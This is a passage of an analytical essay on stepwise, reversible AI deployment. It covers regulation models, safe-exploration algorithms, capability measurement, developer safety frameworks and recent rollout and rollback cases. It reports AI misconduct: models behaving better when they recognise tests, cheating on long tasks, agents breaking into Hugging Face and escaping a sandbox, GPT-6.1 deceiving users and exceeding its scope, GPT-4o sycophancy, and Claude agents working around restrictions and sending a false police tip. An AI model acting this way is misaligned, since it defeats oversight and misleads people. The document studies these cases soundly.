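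Developers also often know more about their systems than regulators do, and regulators may not know how fast developers are learning. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for the policy with the best guaranteed result, however the developer learns. They found that a regulator should let the developer experiment up to a fixed limit, with no extra charge for each further step. Within that limit, the developer can still respond to bad news. Because it has more to gain or less to lose than society does, news bad enough to make it stop would also make the regulator want it to stop.

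The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose that continuing brings a benefit of 1 if a technology is safe and a loss of 9 if it isn't, but the developer bears only 3 of that loss. The developer will continue if it thinks the chance of harm is below 25 percent, while society should stop if the chance is above 10 percent. After a period without accidents, the developer might honestly lower its estimate from 30 to 20 percent and continue, though a regulator with the same estimate would still want to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a fixed limit, there's no bound on how badly this can turn out. The regulator can raise the limit as its own estimate improves, which is a reason to employ people who can understand the technology.

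In a later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by doing with learning by waiting. In their model, developers can't scale the technology back down, and some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed, whatever the scale. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control and knew only what it knows now. It lets the developer go slower than this but not faster, and revises the limit as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better guaranteed result. They also prove that, among policies with an equally good guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway.

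Of these models, this one comes closest to the strategy of small steps, although its steps are irreversible. Going slowly also gives people time to develop protections, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a dangerous technology may become safe in the meantime. However, the proof establishes only what kind of rule is best. To set the limit, a regulator still has to estimate the benefits, the harms and the speed of learning.

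### Where the models stop applying

In both Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's, the best policy is the one with the highest average benefit after subtracting damage. A moderate, fairly likely harm therefore counts the same as an enormous, very unlikely one with the same expected damage. If the damage in Gans's irreversible example were 160 instead of 4, and its probability 0.5 percent instead of 20 percent, the expected damage would not change and the best first step would be 64 percent instead of 69. But if the larger figure stood for human extinction, few people would consider the two cases nearly equivalent. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their way of weighing damage against output may not suit existential risk.

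Both models also have a single decision-maker. With several countries or companies, each would like someone else to run the experiment. In the release example, a company that learns the truth from a competitor's trial can expect 5, while one that runs its own irreversible trial on 20 percent of its customers can expect 4.6. If every company waits for another to go first, nobody learns anything. Competition can also speed up adoption, because a country that delays may fall behind one that doesn't. Guerreiro and colleagues mention a 2026 model by Lian and Schaab of how such competition affects governments' willingness to regulate.

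Another shared assumption is that damage grows in proportion to use. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but one criminal with a copy of a dangerous model might do as much harm as many. Suppose that in the release example a harmful model causes the whole loss of 24 however few people receive it. Releasing it to a share s of users is then worth 10s − 7 on average. A 20 percent release would bring the entire danger but only a fifth of the immediate benefit, so it is worth −5, compared with 0 for never releasing the model and 3 for releasing it fully. This is likely to be the case when a developer publishes a model's weights.

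Society may also learn about AI's harms more slowly than AI changes. Acemoglu and Lensman treat the danger of AI as fixed, so each year without a disaster counts as evidence about all later systems. In their main example, such a year lowers the estimated chance of a disaster only from 20 to 19.2 percent. If that year's new models raised the estimate by one percentage point, it would end the year higher than it started, and it might never fall far enough for the most harmful sectors to switch to AI. Gans assumes that society can act on any warning before the second period begins, which leaves out harms that take longer to appear.

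## How can anyone tell whether the next step is small enough?

A regulator who limits each expansion, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, has to judge how much worse things could get if the limit rose a little. Engineers have an exact rule for the same problem, which they face when a robot or medical device has to learn by trial in the real world. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) designed SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best setting of a device while avoiding any that scores below a fixed floor. They tested it on data from rats with spinal cord injuries, where electrical stimulation can help recovery but a bad choice of electrodes can be painful.

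SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that people already know to be safe. It tests that setting and calculates a lower bound on its safety, a figure that the true safety is very unlikely to fall below. It may then try a new setting only if

lower bound at a tested setting − L × distance to the new setting ≥ floor

As before, L is the most that safety can fall per unit of distance. After SafeOpt tests the new setting, it can measure further steps from there, so the safe region grows outward from the baseline. Because the floor is fixed, a long series of small losses can't carry the search below it.

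Suppose an AI developer scores safety as the share of tasks that a model completes without a serious violation, and measures distance in doublings of training compute. The lower bound on the current model's safety is 0.90 and the floor is 0.70. If safety can fall by at most 0.05 per doubling, the developer may take four doublings at once, or 16 times the compute. If it can fall by as much as 0.20 per doubling, the developer may take only one. The table gives the number of whole doublings allowed in other cases.

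| Lower bound on current safety | L = 0.05 | L = 0.10 | L = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.00 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Better tests can raise the lower bound, but if L is 0.20, even a proof that the current model is perfectly safe would justify only one doubling. A mistake about L is much more serious. A developer who believes L is 0.05 when it is really 0.20 could follow the rule exactly, take four doublings, and end up with a safety of 0.10.

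Past steps give only a lower bound on L. If safety fell by 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04 over the last three doublings, L is at least 0.05, but safety could still fall by 0.40 at the next doubling. Larger experiments don't solve this problem, because any trials used to estimate L must already be safe, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a survey of 18 such algorithms, lists how to estimate L as an open question. An engineer can sometimes derive L for a machine from the physics of its parts, but nobody has a proven L for how an AI system's safety changes with its capability.

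The lower bound can also be wrong. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial problem for which they had a valid L, but used a common shortcut to calculate the uncertainty. In 2,862 runs, the algorithm tried a setting that performed below the floor. Engineers use such shortcuts because mathematically valid bounds can be so cautious that the algorithm never leaves its starting point.

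Some versions drop L. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes one, for small four-rotor aircraft, that relies instead on a statistical model's estimates for untested settings. But those estimates also depend on the assumption that similar settings give similar results. Without some such assumption, a safe search is impossible, because even the first step could be disastrous. And even with a correct L, SafeOpt finds only the best setting that it can reach through safe ones. It will never reach a better setting that lies beyond a dangerous region, much as Bendor's official never reaches full inspection.

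### Being able to get home

SafeOpt treats each trial as separate, so a bad setting doesn't limit later choices. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) studies the harder case in which an action can leave the explorer stuck. The paper compares this to learning to fly a model helicopter, where a sensible beginner stays low enough that the helicopter would still land safely if they shut it down.

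They call a plan of exploration safe at level δ if, whenever someone stops it, the explorer has at least a δ probability of getting back to the starting point. If δ is 0.99, the whole plan may have at most a 1 percent chance of leaving the explorer unable to return. This is stricter than requiring a 99 percent chance of return for each step separately, which would leave only about a 61 percent chance of return after fifty independent steps.

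In one of the counterexamples, a safe plan and an unsafe plan use the same action. They differ in how the rest of the plan uses that action and how often it visits the same places. A rollback plan therefore needs more than a list of approved actions. If an AI agent sends one unreviewed email a day, its owner may be able to repair any damage, but that may no longer be possible if it sends ten thousand.

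In another counterexample, the explorer is certain that a route home exists but has two possible maps, which show different routes. The explorer isn't safe without knowing which route to take. A company is in the same position if it is sure that one of two measures would stop a misbehaving agent, restoring the old model or cancelling the agent's passwords, but doesn't know which and has time to try only one.

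Deciding whether a safe plan exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly but that rejects some safe plans.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined this idea with SafeOpt for a rover on unknown terrain. The rover may visit a new place only if the place is safe, the rover can reach it, and it can return through safe places only. The last condition is easy to forget. A hospital that replaced its radiologists with an AI model would fail it, because going back to radiologists would mean years with too few people to read scans.

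These definitions count a return as a success however long it takes. In AI, a return that takes a year may come long after the harm, so a developer would also have to limit how long a correction may take.

### What is the distance between two AI systems?

SafeOpt's rule needs a measure of distance by which nearby systems are about equally safe. Training compute is the most convenient candidate, since a developer knows it before training begins. But *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it is suitable. The paper examines small language models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random values. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned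 it and others never did.

If distance is measured by size and training compute, two models that match on both are at distance zero. If one has a dangerous skill and the other doesn't, no value of L is large enough, because L times zero is zero. The models in the experiment were tiny by current standards, and larger ones learned more reliably, so chance may matter little for skills that a big model can easily learn. Chance could still determine whether a model acquires a skill that it is only just able to learn.

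Benchmark scores measure what a model can do, but a score close to 100 percent can barely rise as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by task length instead. It times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026.

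A doubling of task length is not a consistent unit for measuring steps, because some doublings add much more difficulty for AI than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found this by reanalysing the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. For AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

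The measurements have also become very uncertain for the best models, partly because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. That range covers more than three and a half doublings, which is too wide to enforce a limit of one doubling at a time. The growth rate is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human timings and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the timings could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

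Benchmark results may also be a poor guide to how well AI does ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths at an 80 percent success rate and finds that projections from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon do whole jobs. It is less reassuring about misuse, because some harmful tasks, such as breaking into a server, have a clear goal and easily checked results, which makes them more like benchmark tasks than office work.

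Counting permissions is easy but misleading because they combine. An agent's tenth permission forms a new pair with each of the nine it already has, and any of these pairs could be as dangerous as the earlier combination of confidential files and email.

For some permissions, though, L is known. Raising an agent's spending limit from $100 to $200 a day adds at most $100 a day to what the agent can lose by spending, however capable the model is, as long as the payment system enforces the limit. The guarantee covers only that kind of loss, and a capable agent may get around the limit, as OpenAI's long-task model did with its sandbox. Still, where developers have a choice, this is a strong argument for taking steps by loosening enforced permissions rather than by increasing raw capability.

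### Do new abilities arrive without warning?

A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more training compute, but particular abilities may not improve as smoothly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the dispute. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the choice of score. An all-or-nothing score, such as whether the whole answer is exactly right, can jump while the model's probability for each correct word rises smoothly.

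This reply explains some of the jumps but doesn't make them harmless. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. If a model's reliability on each step improves from 90 to 95 to 99 percent, its chance of completing the attack rises from about 0.5 to 8 to 61 percent. Only completed attacks harm the victim, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for safety. The smooth score is still useful, because a developer who tracked reliability on individual steps could have seen the danger early.

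Some jumps also show up in the smooth score. In runs studied by Baherwani and colleagues, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. They traced the change to attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. When they put the new patterns into the version from just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

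Even abrupt changes may be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasting, in individual training runs, when a model would develop induction heads, the parts that let it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The forecasts relied on an internal sign that appears before the ability, and they passed a blind test with criteria fixed in advance. They produced no false alarms in 18 runs in which the experimenters had blocked the ability. But the experimenters knew which ability to expect and where to look for its first signs. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that research might one day identify similar signs for abilities such as strategic planning. Without such signs, people still can't predict when a specific ability will appear, though they can predict a model's general performance well, roughly as *Why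 are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes.

The overall pace looked fairly smooth until 2025. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had produced no very large jump. The length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024.

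Forecasters then underestimated progress in 2026. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check little of this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the part of the speed-up that came from AI "very unexpected". They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

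This acceleration was probably gradual inside the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but adding Anthropic's internal models reveals a general speed-up of about 1.9 times. So the public can mistake several small steps for one large one because it sees only some of them. Smooth progress can also outpace safety reviews. If a developer holds a review every four months and its pace doubles, it will make twice as much progress between reviews.

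There is less evidence about whether behaviour changes smoothly, though the unexpected persistence of OpenAI's long-task model suggests that it may not. Qualities such as judgment are even harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A cautious developer should therefore allow for sudden new skills and habits even while the average trend is smooth.

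### A small change in a dangerous place

Another way to keep steps small is to limit how much a model's behaviour changes in total. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under the new model and its probability under the old one, with each action weighted by how likely the new model is to take it. A developer could set a maximum divergence for each update, measured from a version known to be safe.

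The objection is that a very small divergence can come with a very large change in danger. Suppose the old version of an agent deletes a customer's database in one session in a billion, the new version does so in one in ten thousand, and they otherwise behave identically. The divergence is only about 0.001, but at a million sessions a day, deletions would rise from about one every three years to a hundred a day. If the new version instead differed only by opening half its replies with a greeting, up from a tenth, the divergence would be about 0.5, almost 500 times as large, but the change would harm nobody.

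Defenders of the budget can answer that ordinary training doesn't search for the most harmful change the budget allows. Most small changes are spread over many actions and are unlikely to concentrate on the harmful one. This is reasonable protection against accidents, but it is much weaker if something pushes the model towards the harmful action, such as an attacker or a training reward that the model can earn faster by breaking rules.

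A tight enough budget would protect against those too, but the developer could then hardly improve the agent. In the example, keeping the divergence below about 0.0000004 would guarantee at most one deletion in ten million sessions, but would let the share of replies with a greeting rise only from 10 percent to about 10.03 percent. It makes more sense to track the dangerous actions separately and block the worst of them outright.

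### When the model recognises the test

SafeOpt's guarantee also requires that errors in the test results average out to zero. But advanced models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and some behave better when they recognize a test. Their test results then consistently overstate how well they behave in real use, so the errors don't average out.

Suppose a model passes 95 percent of its safety tests, and always passes the ones it recognises. If it recognises half of them, its pass rate on the rest is 90 percent. If it recognises 80 percent, that rate falls to 75 percent, and if it recognises 90 percent, the rate is 50 percent, which is below the floor of 70 percent. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the 95 percent figure without revealing the lower pass rate on unrecognised tests.

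Models can also distort results by cheating. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while hiding an ability makes it look less capable, so a developer can't correct for both by shifting every score in the same direction.

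Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, and can try to measure how often a model recognises them. They can also monitor a limited release, where there is no test to recognise. But a limited release exposes real people to harms the tests should have caught, and a model that behaves well with few permissions may not do so once it has more.

A developer who can't rule out such errors can subtract an allowance for them before applying the rule. With a lower bound of 0.90, a floor of 0.70 and an allowance of 0.10, the developer may take two doublings instead of four if L is 0.05, and none if L is 0.20. Both L and the allowance are matters of judgment, so the developer should publish them before taking the step, while others can still challenge them.

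## Have AI developers moved in steps, and have they taken any back?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fluent English. The company initially withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It used a method it called staged release, publishing a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

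*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study each version before it published the next. OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave outside researchers early access to larger versions. It saw people discussing misuse but found very little actual misuse.

At the last stage, OpenAI reported a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of text from three of the versions. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Each had about twice as many parameters as the one before, so the gain per doubling shrank from about 0.6 to about 0.2. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the largest version.

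Credibility is only a rough guide to harm, though. A propagandist who needs a thousand passable articles gains little from slightly better prose. The ability to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen texts, matters more. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 about 95 percent of the time. But if the detector mislabelled 5 percent of human writing, and GPT-2 had written one article in a hundred, about five in six of the flagged articles would be written by people.

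OpenAI set only loose conditions for the last release. In August, it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the third version might change this. It set no figure for how much misuse would be too much. Two days after the August release, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of computing time. After that, OpenAI could have kept very little from the public by withholding its own version.

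Many specialists thought from the start that OpenAI's caution was misplaced. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that the reaction among academic language researchers was largely negative, and that some claimed the model was nothing special and OpenAI wanted publicity. The absence of serious harm supports them, but the research that OpenAI and its partners did in those nine months was useful. The larger defect was that OpenAI could not reverse the staged release. Anyone could download and keep each version, so OpenAI could stop after a bad result but could not return to the previous stage.

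### Iterative deployment

In June 2020, OpenAI let customers use GPT-3 over the internet while keeping the model on its own computers. This meant it could add customers gradually, watch what they did and cut off anyone who misused the model.

OpenAI came to call this approach iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to adapt, and that releasing weaker systems first leaves fewer situations in which a developer has only one chance to get things right. The company also had evidence that releasing a system can reveal misuse its developer did not expect. Its earlier worries had centred on disinformation, but *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) described misuse that included spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies.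 OpenAI (2023) credited iterative deployment with improving its safety procedures in the first version of its rules on catastrophic risk.

In its statement of safety principles, OpenAI attributes its caution over GPT-2 to an older view that AI would reach human level in one sudden leap. On that view, a developer had to practise for the leap by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI no longer expects such a leap, so it prefers to learn from each system it releases.

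The argument that developers learn from each release is strongest for misuse, because millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. It is a weaker reason to release something early, because users often discover a fault when it harms them, and a company that sells access has a commercial reason to describe any launch as a chance to learn. A developer can also learn from each release how to take the next step without finding any reason to stop.

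OpenAI has since moved some way towards accepting limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### What has to happen before the next step?

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do if a model acquires dangerous abilities. The current versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 (2026); Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (2026); and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (2025). OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, but it still applied the current version to a new model in September.

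| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment | Regular reports on risk, and models much more capable than those already covered | A new frontier model, a large advance in an internal agent, or a major change in how people can use an existing model | Regular tests for early signs of a critical capability level |
| What a dangerous result demands | An account of the danger, the safeguards and the remaining risk | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | Stronger security, and an argument that release is safe enough |
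| Who decides | Anthropic's leaders, with outside review of some reports | OpenAI's leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

All three companies keep the final decision for themselves. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which leadership can accept or reject.

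Anthropic has changed its gate the most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (GovAI) explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise, partly because a pause by one company might let less careful rivals move ahead. It added recommendations for the whole industry, a public roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports, which the company planned to publish every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

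The new arrangement may produce more candid evidence, because staff have a strong incentive to conclude that a model is still just below a threshold when crossing it would force their company to stop. But a report might show that the risk is high while no rule requires Anthropic to hold back the next model.

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework was stronger in some places and weaker in others. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the revision's attention to misaligned models inside the company, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. But the article argues that the framework commits OpenAI to very little because it doesn't state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness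 Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the old "Critical" level had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

Google DeepMind moved the other way five months later. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that its framework would cover more kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, and would require safety reviews for some large internal deployments. Version 3.1 then raised the security standard for models that criminals might misuse, so that it covers attacks by insiders and well-resourced groups as well as ordinary hackers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the update an improvement overall, but finds its new governance section thin and its outside accountability limited.

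Developers change these rules often. Google DeepMind has published four versions in 23 months, and Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. Revising rules is part of learning, but a developer that relaxes one should be able to name the result that justified the change, and pressure from competitors doesn't count as such a result. The NIH could do this when it relaxed its gene-splicing rules.

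### Gates that held, and for how long

OpenAI's Astra model was the first to meet a "Critical" threshold under the company's framework. In July 2026, before that finding, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that did not involve Astra. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. The reporter Seetharaman described this as a pause in much of the company's model development.

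On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model. It expanded safety testing and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

In further tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could take control of a computer when someone opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that these results put the model over the threshold and that its new safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome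 to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but at first reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers.

The gate delayed research and took up computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it checked. In mid-August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, and much other research was waiting for more secure systems. Still, only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release, and OpenAI set the threshold, chose the safeguards and judged them itself. Its framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the critical standard. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted the large run on 28 August.

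The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. An attacker who tried ten such prompts, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, would still get past this layer about 59 percent of the time. Other layers, such as automatic filters and account monitoring, would then have to catch the attack. OpenAI also ran simulated tests that deliberately gave the models chances to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, unless Astra recognised that some of these chances were planted.

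OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, largely because it kept to its instructions and permissions. Less than four weeks later, the company cancelled the October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the new model fell short in those same areas. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy but did not quite meet the bar for staying within its authorised scope or telling users what work it had done. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* adds, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose its actions. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra was a poor guide to the results of the next, apparently smaller step.

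*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1. No published threshold required the company to hold the model back. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not deception. The decision speaks well of the people who made it, but different people could have released the model without breaking a written rule. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, so customers lost nothing they already had. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. Jain had given no score that a replacement would have to reach, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much had improved.

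Anthropic made one step smaller by restricting who could use a new model. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos, which has strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It has kept the Mythos line separate from its public models, and in November it introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 alongside Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model.

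Anthropic can easily loosen or tighten a restriction of this kind by adding or removing customers. The restriction's value depends on how quickly programmers repair the flaws. If the chosen organisations find a thousand and repair fifty before a rival releases a comparable model, attackers can still look for the other 950. Astra reached the public about five months after the first Mythos release, so defenders had little time. Everyone outside the chosen group also has to wait for access, including small companies that can't afford security staff.

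Because of security concerns, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to stagger access to GPT-5.6 and have each customer approved separately, Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the public.

### Steps taken back

On 25 April 2025, ten days after it stopped tracking persuasion, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and rash decisions. Within two days the company had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about another day. OpenAI therefore took about four days from release to reverse the update, on a service with some 500 million weekly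 users.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had made several changes to the training, including adding a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in the standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

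The company ran a small trial before the full release, as the strategy recommends, and the trial still failed. It mainly measured whether people liked the replies, and people tend to like flattery. The testers' unease was better evidence, but the company had no rule for what to do when their concerns conflicted with its measurements.

Withdrawing GPT-4o itself was much harder than withdrawing the sycophantic update, which few people wanted back. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, including some who had come to depend on the model for company or creative work, and OpenAI restored it to paying customers within days. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, and again met organised protests. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, though that is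 still hundreds of thousands of people in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Both withdrawals were technically similar, since the company only had to send users to a different model. But people had used the update for four days and GPT-4o for fifteen months. A developer that might want to withdraw a model should therefore decide early, before many people have organised their work or lives around it.

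Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reports that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic made this change even though it considered the effects of the actions minimal.

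According to Fortune, one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police treated the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic could cut off internet access quickly once it knew what had happened, so most of the time it took to correct the problem was spent detecting it.

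The suspension also made the tests less informative. An agent that will browse the web for customers is now tested on imitation websites, which may lack the odd layouts and dead links of real ones. The agent may also recognise more easily that it is being tested. Anthropic accepted this loss to protect people who never agreed to take part in its experiments. The incidents also show that learning in the lab is not automatically safe, because a test with a live connection is already a small release.

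### How far can a developer go back?

These cases suggest a rough ranking of decisions, from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Decision | What the developer can take back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a model on its own computers | The model, often within a day | Harm already done, and whatever users have saved |
| Give an agent a permission | The permission, often within seconds | Deleted files, sent messages and disclosed secrets |
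| Let people and businesses come to depend on a model | The model, at a rising cost | Lost skills, disrupted work and products that no longer function |
| Publish a method | Only its own copy of the text | Knowledge that others can use and improve |
| Publish a model's weights | Nothing outside its own computers | Complete working copies |

The order can change with the stakes. Letting an AI system operate a chemical plant could do more lasting damage than publishing the weights of a weak chatbot. The order also depends on the developer having kept the older model and the staff who know how to run it.

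Published weights come below published methods because someone with the weights can run the model at once and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, while someone who reads how to train a dangerous model still needs data, chips and skill. A method can do more harm in the long run, though, because other developers can apply it to much stronger models.

A model can move from the top of this table to the bottom without any decision by its developer. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own computers before publishing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper also notes that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can therefore fully withdraw access only if the weights haven't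 leaked.

Before OpenAI released open-weight models again in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Even then, it did not reach the "High" level of the company's framework. This test suits an irreversible release better than testing the model with its safeguards on, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. The result depends on the researchers' skill, though, and later fine-tuning methods may produce a more dangerous model.

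### Models that never leave the laboratory

Staged public release provides evidence about the version the public gets. Developers use other versions first, sometimes for months, and some finished models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, never reach the public. Those models may be more capable than anything on sale, and their developers may give them access to research computers and private code.

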